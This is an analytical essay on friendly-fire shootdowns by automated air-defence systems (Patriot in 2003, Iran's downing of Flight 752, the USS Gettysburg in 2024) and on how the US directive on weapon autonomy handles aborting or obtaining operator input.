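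This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. The arrangement he describes added a hold to a system that continued by default. It worked only if everyone remembered that making a launcher ready meant permitting it to fire.

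On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, on his way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes the operators as "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

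The tactical director at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." As Hawley tells it, the director only wanted to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. White reported two launches by radio and tried to evade the missiles. They hit in less than ten seconds and killed him.

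Press accounts of the official summary differ on whether the command centre meant to fire. The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered the launch. According to the summary as quoted by NBC News, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two interceptors were launched, and soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted wording fits Hawley's version better.

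It is also unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command said the batteries mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference caused the radar to show a false track. He says the interceptor, a new type with its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found no missile where the computer had sent it and locked on to White's F/A-18 instead. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

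If the same interference misled both batteries, their agreement added very little evidence that a missile was there. Suppose a battery is twenty times as likely to report a missile when one is there as when none is. Two independent reports would then be 400 times as likely with a real missile as without one. But if a single fault causes both reports, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at twenty. Operators who treated the reports as independent would have thought their evidence twenty times stronger than it was.

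A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. To abort, someone would have had to doubt the track during the missiles' few seconds of flight, just after the crews at two batteries and a command centre had persuaded one another that it was real.

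The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. The change turned out to do no harm, but only because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place.

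### Two wrong shots in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. By a conservative count, eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

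The Tornado and the F/A-18 bring the total to eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Hawley gives the same count. So 18% of Patriot's engagements were mistakes, and none of the eleven was against a real anti-radiation missile, the threat the self-defence rule was meant to address.

The board's explanation is based on how many friendly aircraft the batteries were exposed to. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and about 60 Patriot fire units were in the region. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile engaged. Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at least once.

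Multiplying the two figures gives about 2.5 million pairings of an aircraft with a fire unit, so two fatal errors amount to a rate below one in a million. No peacetime test could have established such a rate in advance. To be 95% confident that errors occur less than once in a million encounters, testers would need about three million encounters without an error. A system that met this standard could still have made the two fatal errors of 2003.

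The argument is sound, but it makes Patriot look somewhat more reliable than it was. Most aircraft never came near most of the batteries, so the true number of encounters was smaller and the error rate higher. The calculation also omits misclassifications that did not end in a launch, and there is testimony that these were common. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on automated-system failures, Riggs recalled that screens had shown ballistic missiles that turned out to be friendly aircraft or nothing at all. Riggs was once in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

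That is one reporter's recollection, but there were earlier warnings. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a military evaluation in March 2000. It also quoted Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, who thought the radar was good enough to tell an aeroplane from a missile but wondered whether the software used that information properly. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, which was no surprise because many training exercises had shown the same problem. Its members were puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

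The board also found that air-defence systems shared much less information than people tended to assume. A battery could be "very much alone", connected mainly to its battalion, and sometimes only weakly. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over major actions and adding protections such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

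### Operators who watch a machine

Giving people more control helps only if they can use it, and Hawley has spent much of his career explaining why they often can't. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automation made sense there because the stakes were extreme and commanders would have accepted large risks. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are harder to classify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

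That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automation in air defence. More than a decade later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley has an interest in showing that he foresaw the problems, but the general causes he names, untested trust and poor training, match those that the RAF Board and the Defense Science Board found.

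The operator of an automatic system usually has little to do but must notice the rare moment when something is wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at this kind of monitoring because they cannot stay alert for long when nothing happens, and they stop checking a machine that is usually right. Because the machine does the work, they also lose track of the wider situation and need time to catch up.

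After 1991 the Army also reduced the Patriot crews' experience and training, and the training that remained emphasised rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew is officially in control. He is no longer sure what adequate training for such a job would be.

After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. It added oversight to the decision to fire and began using incidents like those in Iraq to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that training had not got much longer and that crews still moved on before they were proficient. Similar errors continued to appear in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

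Hawley would keep the automatic mode, since people approving every shot could not cope with a large missile attack. But he objects that its design is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without stopping it. The standby arrangement of April 2003 was an attempt to create such a point with a control intended for something else.

The Navy's Aegis system gives crews finer control. A captain can choose how much automation to allow for different kinds of threat, based on features such as speed, height and direction. Scharre, who has watched Aegis crews train, says they write and test these settings in advance and reserve the most automatic ones for the gravest situations. Aegis also has a key-operated switch that, like Patriot's standby setting, prevents firing until an officer orders a change. Aegis crews have practised with the switch and know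 that turning the key gives permission to shoot, whereas the Patriot director did not think that "ready" gave that permission.

Training and culture differ too. Hawley points to research on "high-reliability organizations", which keep accidents rare in dangerous and unpredictable work by staying constantly wary. Two of his three examples, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, are naval. He writes that the Army's Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

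The comparison is imperfect because an Aegis ship has its own captain, command centre and powerful radar, so it is seldom as isolated as the battery in Kuwait was. Careful control of the automation also doesn't protect against human mistakes. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and so was USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops were using, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterattack, Iran put its air defences on their highest alert and deployed mobile missile units around Tehran, but it left the airspace over the city open to airliners.

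One of these units was an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles. At 6:12 am, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main international airport. Less than three minutes later, the Tor's operator fired a missile at it, and then another. All 176 people on board died. For three days, Iranian officials denied that a missile was involved.

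Iran's explanation begins with a mistake in setting up the vehicle. After such a unit moves, its crew may need to align its direction system with true north. According to *PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020), the crew misaligned the system after a short move, so it showed every object 107 degrees clockwise from its real position. Iran's final report (March 2021) put the error at 105 degrees.

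| | True direction | Direction shown to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Where the airliner was, seen from the unit | 143° (south-east, towards the airport) | 250° (west-south-west) |
| Where the airliner was heading | 309° (north-west) | 52° (north-east) |

An airliner leaving Tehran therefore looked like an object arriving from the direction of Iraq. (The figure of 52 degrees seems to be a small slip. Adding 107 to 309 gives 56 degrees, and Janes, a defence publisher, noticed that the map in the Iranian report used 56.)

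By the Iranian account, the operator detected the object at 6:13:56 and tried to report it to a coordination centre 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. The operator classified the object as a threat and fired the first missile 20 seconds after trying to report it, without an answer. The missile exploded near the aircraft about 18 seconds later. The operator saw that the target was still moving and fired a second missile 12 seconds after that.

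The rules, as Iran reported them, did not allow either launch. An operator who could not reach the coordination centre and had received no order to fire was "not authorized to fire". The procedure's designers intended this rule as a safeguard against other errors. The Iranian investigators list its failure as one of four that together led to the shootdown, along with the misalignment, the lost message and the wrong identification. They argue that preventing any one of the four would have saved the aircraft.

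The information needed to identify Flight 752 as an airliner was available elsewhere in Iran's air-defence network. Since about 4 am the military had required airliners to get its approval before starting their engines, so that air-defence units would not mistake them for enemies. It approved Flight 752 at 5:55, nearly 20 minutes before the Tor unit fired. Either that information never reached the unit or the operator did not connect it with an object that seemed to be coming from Iraq.

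### What Canada's investigators disputed

The dead included 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada. A team of Canadian officials examined Iran's account using public evidence and classified intelligence, and published its findings in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The team accepted much of the account. It thought that a misalignment was likely, that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, and that nobody had planned the attack. It had no information to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval.

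Its main objection was to Iran's attempt to blame only the operator. Whether that blame is fair depends largely on what the unit was doing in the hour before the attack. According to Iran's final report, the misalignment occurred at 4:54, when the vehicle moved 100 metres, and the unit was on standby from then until 6:07. Four other airliners took off in that period. If the radar was off, as standby would normally imply, the operator saw none of them. Flight 752 would then have been the first departing airliner to appear on the misaligned screen, and nobody would have had much chance to notice the error.

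The Canadian team found this hard to believe because a unit expecting an American attack had no good reason to sit inactive for 73 minutes, and such a vehicle does not normally need realigning after so short a move. It thought the unit was likely operational throughout. If so, the four earlier airliners would also have seemed to come from the south-west, and the operator would very likely have asked the command post about them. Officers there should have noticed that the unit's directions disagreed with everyone else's and taken it out of action until its crew fixed the fault.

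This is a plausible inference, but the team published no record of any exchange about the earlier flights, and readers can't check the classified material behind its conclusions. Its version also raises the question of why an operator who had already seen four apparent intruders turn out to be airliners would fire at the fifth. Iran's version does not raise this question. Iran could settle the matter by releasing the unit's recordings. It excluded the military's actions from its accident investigation, a decision that Canada's transport safety board criticised.

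Government of Canada investigators also questioned the account of the failed message, and could not confirm that the operator had tried to send one. They found no evidence of jamming, which an Iranian general had raised as a possibility, and thought an overloaded network or overworked command staff more likely. Any such failure should have affected other units too, but Iran did not say that it had. A military that expects heavy radio traffic in a crisis should also provide another way to reach headquarters.

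Iran had judged the risk of misidentifying aircraft leaving the airport to be "low". The Canadian team called this severely flawed, because crews on high alert were watching airspace that they knew airliners were using. Iran could have closed the airspace or warned the airlines before the flight departed, but did neither. This may be the most important finding for the victims' families, because closing the airspace would have protected everyone on board from the later errors.

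The operator had other ways to detect the mistake. A misaligned display gives the wrong direction but should not affect speed or height, so a climbing airliner should still have looked different from an incoming cruise missile, as it should have on the Vincennes. But the Canadian team did not know how precisely this Tor displayed height. If the Tor had an IFF system, it may have been unable to communicate with a civilian transponder. This type of vehicle can carry a camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights, although lights near the horizon could have interfered. The operator probably could have aborted either missile by cutting off its radar guidance before it reached the aircraft.

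### An isolated crew's permission to fire

The Patriot crew in Kuwait could fire in self-defence without hearing from headquarters, while the Iranian operator, as Iran describes the rules, had to hold fire. The stricter rule failed to prevent the far worse disaster because the Tor could launch without a signal from the coordination centre. Holding fire therefore depended entirely on the operator's obedience, and according to an Iranian general, he had ten seconds to decide.

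Iran has an interest in describing the rule as strict, since that places the blame on a junior soldier. Canada's investigators thought commanders had probably delegated authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual that night. But they thought it very unlikely that the operator had been given this authority, so the rule probably did exist.

Nobody involved in the Tornado's loss seems to have known at the time that the crucial evidence was bad. The aircrew had no warning that their IFF was dead, and the Patriot crew had no reason to suspect that this particular aircraft's IFF had failed. The Patriot crew knew they lacked their communications equipment, and people higher up knew from exercises that Mode 4 was unreliable. Neither fact affected the decision, because the self-defence rule depended on the computer's classification, which carried no indication of uncertainty.

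By 2 April the commanders knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, so they had put the launchers on standby. They knew that the system sometimes produced false tracks, but not that this track was false. The operators became more confident as the reports came in, and nobody asked whether the two batteries might share a fault.

The Iranian operator apparently did not know about the heading error either, but must have known that no answer had come. The great advantage of the Iranian rule over the American one is that it did not require anyone to realise that the radar picture was wrong. A missing reply is easy to notice, and it should have stopped even an operator who was certain that a cruise missile was coming.

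The cost rule supports a hold near an airport. If a cruise missile would have killed 20 people and shooting down an airliner would kill the 176 on board, the operator needed to be about 90% sure the object was a missile before firing. One unidentified object from an unexpected direction could hardly justify that confidence on a night when airliners were taking off at intervals of a few minutes to half an hour.

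Iran could have enforced its rule with a lock that prevented the unit from firing until the coordination centre sent a signal. That would have saved Flight 752 if the centre had recognised the airliner. But the unit would also have been unable to fire whenever the network was overloaded. Overload is most likely during a real attack, and attackers usually strike air-defence units first. The Air Force accepted a similar risk when it took away Patriot's authority to fire in April 2003, and it was lucky that no missiles came while the restriction was in place.

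## A warship with faulty identification equipment: USS Gettysburg, 2024

The missiles on the American cruiser USS Gettysburg had a partial safety lock when the ship shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the Aegis combat system, describes the lock in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any launch, the ship automatically sends the target a query in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF, and it cannot fire if a valid reply comes back. A lock on the Iranian Tor would have prevented firing until a signal arrived, whereas the Gettysburg's prevented it only if one did. A fault that blocked replies therefore left the crew free to fire at their own aircraft.

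The ship had had such faults for weeks. The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its command investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown mainly to human failings: the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its group, the group worked together poorly, and the crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently to stop a mistake.

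### From radar contact to launch

The carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts entered the Red Sea in mid-December to fight the Houthis. One escort, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, was the group's air and missile defence commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). On the evening of 21 December, the carrier's jets made their first strike on Yemen, and the Houthis answered with cruise missiles and drones sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

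Shortly before midnight GMT, most of the jets had landed. A Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft was returning at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its wingman followed five nautical miles behind at 5,000 feet. According to Air Force Times, observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier.

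*Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by the Indian Air Force officer Shukla, quotes the Navy's report at length. It says the ship detected the two jets at 23:23 and fired at the tanker in self-defence at 23:24, though Air Force Times puts the launch a minute later. The ship's displays labelled the jets "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The tanker's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit.

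The cruiser then fired at the wingman. Shukla puts the gap between the shots at 40 seconds, while WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025) puts it at 92. The wingman's pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and exploded in the sea. AP (2025) reports that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact, but the aircrew's accounts describe only a miss. The Gettysburg was about to fire at another friendly aircraft when someone on board yelled "abort".

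### Which systems had failed, and who knew

Besides IFF, the crew had two networks that should have shown them where friendly aircraft were. Link 16 is a radio network on which each aircraft regularly transmits its position and identity. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines the radar data of several ships and aircraft into one picture. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the E-2D radar plane overhead also had radar trouble.

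| System | Fault | Who knew | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | About 11 failures a day in the week before; five failures and resets in the last five hours | Crew members who logged and reset it, but apparently not the team on duty | Shukla; TWZ |
| Link 16 | Out from about 18:00 to just after 21:00; frequent short losses | The crew, who reported the long outage | Air Force Times; Shukla |
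| CEC | Down | The crew, who did not report it | Station HYPO |
| Ship's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the launches | The crew, who had reduced it | TWZ |

The IFF system failed in several ways. Old replies sometimes stayed on the screen, and Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear. Intermittent faults like these are harder to manage than a complete failure because the display looks normal between them.

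The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. WVTF reports that some people had been on watch for more than nine hours, so a few who saw that evening's resets may still have been in the room. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

What those aboard the carrier knew is less clear. Shukla says the ship's crew did not report the five resets, although a standing order required every American unit to have fully working IFF, and that the strike group was unaware of the problem. But Air Force Times says the group had left weeks of IFF failures essentially unaddressed, and Business Insider says the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment. These accounts could all be true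 if senior officers knew the ship had a chronic weakness but not how bad it was that night.

The crew probably did not know the cause. Eyer says the software that handles IFF data had undisclosed defects that sometimes held back Mode 5 replies, the aircraft's own position reports, and reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators. He wrote in early 2025, before the investigation was public, and relied on unnamed sources. A Navy officer later partly supported his account, telling reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet.

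### The people who had the right answer

By Eyer's account, one operator on the Gettysburg did get a valid Mode 5 reply from the tanker. Then the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter and lost track of the jet, and when the radar found it again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. On the carrier, at least one person said over the air-defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist.

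The published findings don't confirm each of these episodes, but they are consistent with the overall account. Watch teams across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to the passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). TWZ says that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

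The carrier could have overruled the cruiser. The group used "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act on their own judgment unless a superior stops them. In effect, this was a supervised system made up of people, and it continued by default. The carrier's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the wingman. Stopping it would have been difficult in 40 seconds, and more reasonable to expect in 92.

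Lack of practice made this worse. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, but these left out the plan for the defensive fighters. When the Truman's staff switched strike jets to air defence during the evening, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors and object. The change made it harder to track which jets were still in the air.

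The investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, much as Hawley had criticised the training of Patriot crews. The criticism is fair, but relying less on the technology is a lot to ask of a watch team that nobody had told about the fault. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame and wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency.

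### Why permission to fire stayed the same

The log showed days before the engagement that the ship's identification equipment was unreliable. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems are all working, and that known faults in IFF and the data links called for tighter control, which nobody imposed.

Eyer says that ships under attack that night were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is close to the weapons-free status. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), written the year after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, observed that aircraft had long had to prove they were friendly. That is reasonable only while the ship can receive the proof. If Eyer is right about the software, the tanker may have been replying correctly while the ship lost the replies.

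Suppose that half of the unidentified objects heading for the ship are missiles, which never answer an IFF query, and the other half are friendly aircraft. If only 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, an object that stays silent has a 98% probability of being a missile. If the ship's equipment loses every reply, all the friendly aircraft appear silent too, and the probability stays at 50%.

This does not mean that the ship should have let the objects come. With the earlier figures of 2 aircrew and 60 sailors, the threshold for firing is still about 3%. The fault changes how long the crew should be willing to wait. Let p be the probability of a missile and d the added chance that a delay lets a real one through. Firing at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 2. Waiting for a check that settles the question has an expected loss of p × 60 × d. So waiting is better when

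d < (1 − p) / (30 × p).

If there is a 98% chance that an object is a missile, the crew should wait only if the delay adds less than 0.07 percentage points to the chance of a hit. The limit rises to 3.3 points if the chance that it is a missile is 50%, and to 30 points if that chance is 10%, as may well be true while a carrier is landing its jets. A crew that does not know its IFF is broken will think it has almost no time to check when it may have plenty.

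### A rule tied to the health of the equipment

The simplest rule, moving the ship from "free" to "tight" whenever its IFF became unreliable, would probably not have saved the tanker by itself. The crew believed it had identified a cruise missile, so it could have fired under "tight" as well, and in any case it was acting in self-defence. A useful rule therefore has to govern what evidence the crew may use to identify something as a missile, as well as when it may shoot.

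Under such a rule, a missing IFF reply would no longer count as evidence that an aircraft was hostile once the equipment had failed a check. The crew would need a second source before declaring an object hostile, and would have to call the carrier before firing at anything that flew like a jet coming in to land. The call mattered most that night because the second source might have failed along with the first. If Eyer is right, IFF replies, position reports and electronic warfare reports were all getting stuck in the same software, so one fault could have affected several of them, as may have happened with two Patriot batteries in 2003. A voice call would have bypassed that software, and the carrier's approach controllers were already talking to the tanker.

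The operators could also have checked the aircraft's speed. The tanker was flying at 300 knots, while the missile in the earlier example, travelling at 300 metres per second, does about 580 knots. Full radar coverage had only just been restored, so the operators had little time to establish a track, but even a rough speed should have raised doubt that it was a missile.

The combat system would have to apply the rule itself, because the standing order already relied on the crew to report the fault and the resets still went unreported. Every few minutes, the system could query an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the E-2D, and confirm that the reply reached the operator's screen. Testing only the transmitter would miss a fault in the software behind it. If no known friendly aircraft had answered recently, the launch lock would stop allowing a launch on the grounds that a target had not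 replied. The system would also need a rule for when to rely on the equipment again, since equipment that fails five times in five hours keeps appearing to recover.

### What the rule would have risked

A stricter rule could have led to deaths on the same night. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the strike group spent several hours fighting off cruise missiles and drones. At 21:09, two ships each fired an SM-2 at an incoming missile. If a missile arrives 50 seconds after detection, as in the earlier example, a 20-second call to the carrier would use 40% of the time, and the interceptor needs part of the remaining time to reach its target.

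The rule would therefore need an exception for objects that are too fast or too close for a call, where the default after a failed check would still be to fire. Two jets at 300 knots and several thousand feet would probably have fallen outside the exception. Slow attack drones would have too, but they leave more time for a call.

How often the rule applied would also matter. If each of the last five failures had restricted the ship for ten minutes, the restriction would have covered a sixth of those five hours. If the ship had needed an hour without a fault to regain normal permission, it might have been restricted for most of the evening, including the worst of the attack. The group could have given the air-defence role to another ship, but the fault was common across the fleet, so the replacement might have had it too.

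The group could instead have restricted the aircraft, for example by making returning jets follow a fixed route at a fixed height and having the carrier tell the cruiser by voice about each one. This would have taken time, fuel and controllers' attention, but the ship could still have fired everywhere else. It seems the best option for a ship with unreliable IFF in the middle of an attack, but it works only if the cruiser has the plan, and Gettysburg had just a couple of slides instead of the full plan.

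Shukla writes that after the loss, the group sharply reduced its flying and tightened its missile-defence procedures. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

### The friendly-fire losses of 2026

Friendly fire brought down more American fighters in 2026. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during an Iranian attack on the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti time, and all six aircrew survived. TWZ (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, from three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the F-16 lost on 4 December.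 The military's explanation of that loss was only a preliminary assessment, and was the first it had given in public, according to Pitas and Lang (2026) in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. These reports describe fighters with human pilots and do not show a failure of automation.

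## The United States directive: end the attack or ask an operator

Since 2012 the Pentagon has required a weapon to end its attack or ask a person if it cannot carry out the attack as its commanders intended. The rule is a single clause in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and is the closest thing the United States has to an official default action.

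The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which it defines as weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It is internal policy and bans neither. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A weapon complies with the clause if it ends every attack it cannot complete within its limits, even if it never consults an operator.

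The original text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). A 2017 amendment, included in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), only updated titles and references. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version and changed the clause in several ways.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The weapon cannot finish in the intended time | The weapon cannot finish within the intended time and area, or within other environmental and operational constraints |
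| What the weapon must do | End the attack or "seek" input from a human operator before continuing | End the attack or "obtain" input from an operator before continuing |
| What testing and training must provide | They must "ensure" that weapons behave this way | They must give "sufficient confidence" that weapons finish within their limits |
| Separate rule for lost communications | Yes, for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles | No |

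### "Seek" and "obtain"

Suppose a drone is attacking a missile launcher. Its commander gave it until noon, it is now one minute past, and its radio is dead. The 2012 wording requires the drone to end the attack or "seek" operator input before continuing. Read literally, this would let the drone send a request, wait briefly and then attack without an answer. The 2023 wording requires it to have the answer before continuing, so if it cannot reach its operator, it must eventually abort.

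The 2023 rule allows an unsure weapon to hold while it waits for an operator's reply, because the clause sets no deadline for one. A drone could circle and repeat its request, which neither ends nor continues the attack, and then abort when its fuel runs low. The rule does not allow it to continue the attack without an answer.

The drafters may have meant this all along. One official, quoted anonymously by the Department of Defense, called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Both were describing the whole directive, not this verb. But an engineer would program the two verbs differently, and only the 2023 version clearly rules out treating an operator's silence as consent.

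The 2023 text also drops the word "human" before "operator". This probably changes nothing, because the glossary defines an operator as a person, so approval from another computer would not count.

Adding geographic area to the clause matters more. Under the 2012 wording, a drone that strayed into the wrong valley but was still on schedule did not trigger the clause. Under the 2023 wording it does, unless a navigation error puts its calculated position inside its area.

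If the drone aborts, the commander loses the target, and a launcher that gets away may fire that afternoon. Continuing endangers anyone who has moved into the area since the commander approved the strike, and the drone may be unable to detect them. For a planned strike near civilians, the cost rule in the first section gave a threshold of 95%, so aborting by default seems right for most weapons of this kind. The case for aborting is much weaker when the weapon is defending people who cannot leave.

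### The rule on lost communications

A separate sentence in the 2012 directive required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version does not include that sentence.

Much of the old rule's effect survives through a review requirement. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Since 2023, semi-autonomous weapons can skip this review only if they have no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone programmed to pick its own targets once its link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review. The old rule was itself only a condition for skipping the review, and the senior officials could approve weapons that did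 not meet it.

The Pentagon lost a rule about behaviour, because the 2023 condition depends on what the designers intend, whereas the 2012 sentence covered whatever the weapon would do. If a software fault made a drone attack a new target after losing its link, the drone's design would clearly have broken the old rule. Under the new text, the event counts as a "failure", a term whose definition lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the causes. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The old rule was also easy to check, because testers could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked anything new.

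Neither version stops a weapon from continuing against a target that its operator chose before the link failed. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier models of the Switchblade 600, a munition that can circle before it attacks, could do this. The "terminate or obtain" clause would not apply as long as the munition could still finish within its limits, because the clause does not list a lost link as a trigger. A commander who wants the weapon to stop when its link fails could make a working link one of the mission's operational constraints. The wording seems broad enough to allow this, but the directive does not require it.

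### Doubt about the target

The clause names time, area and other constraints, but it doesn't mention doubt or set a level of confidence below which a weapon must stop. That makes it a poor fit for the mistakes American crews have made. In the shootdowns by the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg, the crews or their computers were wrong about what was in the air; the problem was not a missed deadline or a weapon outside its area. (Only the Gettysburg's case came after the directive.) In each case a person had also given some input before the launch. By Hawley's account, the Patriot director did not mean to fire, but the order to bring launchers to "ready" was still operator input, and it removed the last barrier to the launch that killed Lieutenant White. The directive requires displays that show the system's status and that trained operators can readily understand, which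 should help, but the operator may still have no better information than the machine.

There is good reason not to set a single threshold in a department-wide policy, since the cost rule gave thresholds from 3% to 95% in different situations. The directive could instead require each programme to choose a threshold for each type of target, justify it, and test whether the weapon's stated confidence is accurate. A programme can already do this by treating a minimum confidence as an operational constraint, so that a drop below it would trigger the clause. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for ambiguous terms and judged it an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The ambiguity here lets each programme decide whether doubt triggers the clause, so a careless programme could ignore it.

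The directive rejects the idea that a weapon should always stop when in doubt. Its 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not as "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is close to the cost rule because it also counts a failure to attack as a loss, but the directive never explains how to decide what is acceptable.

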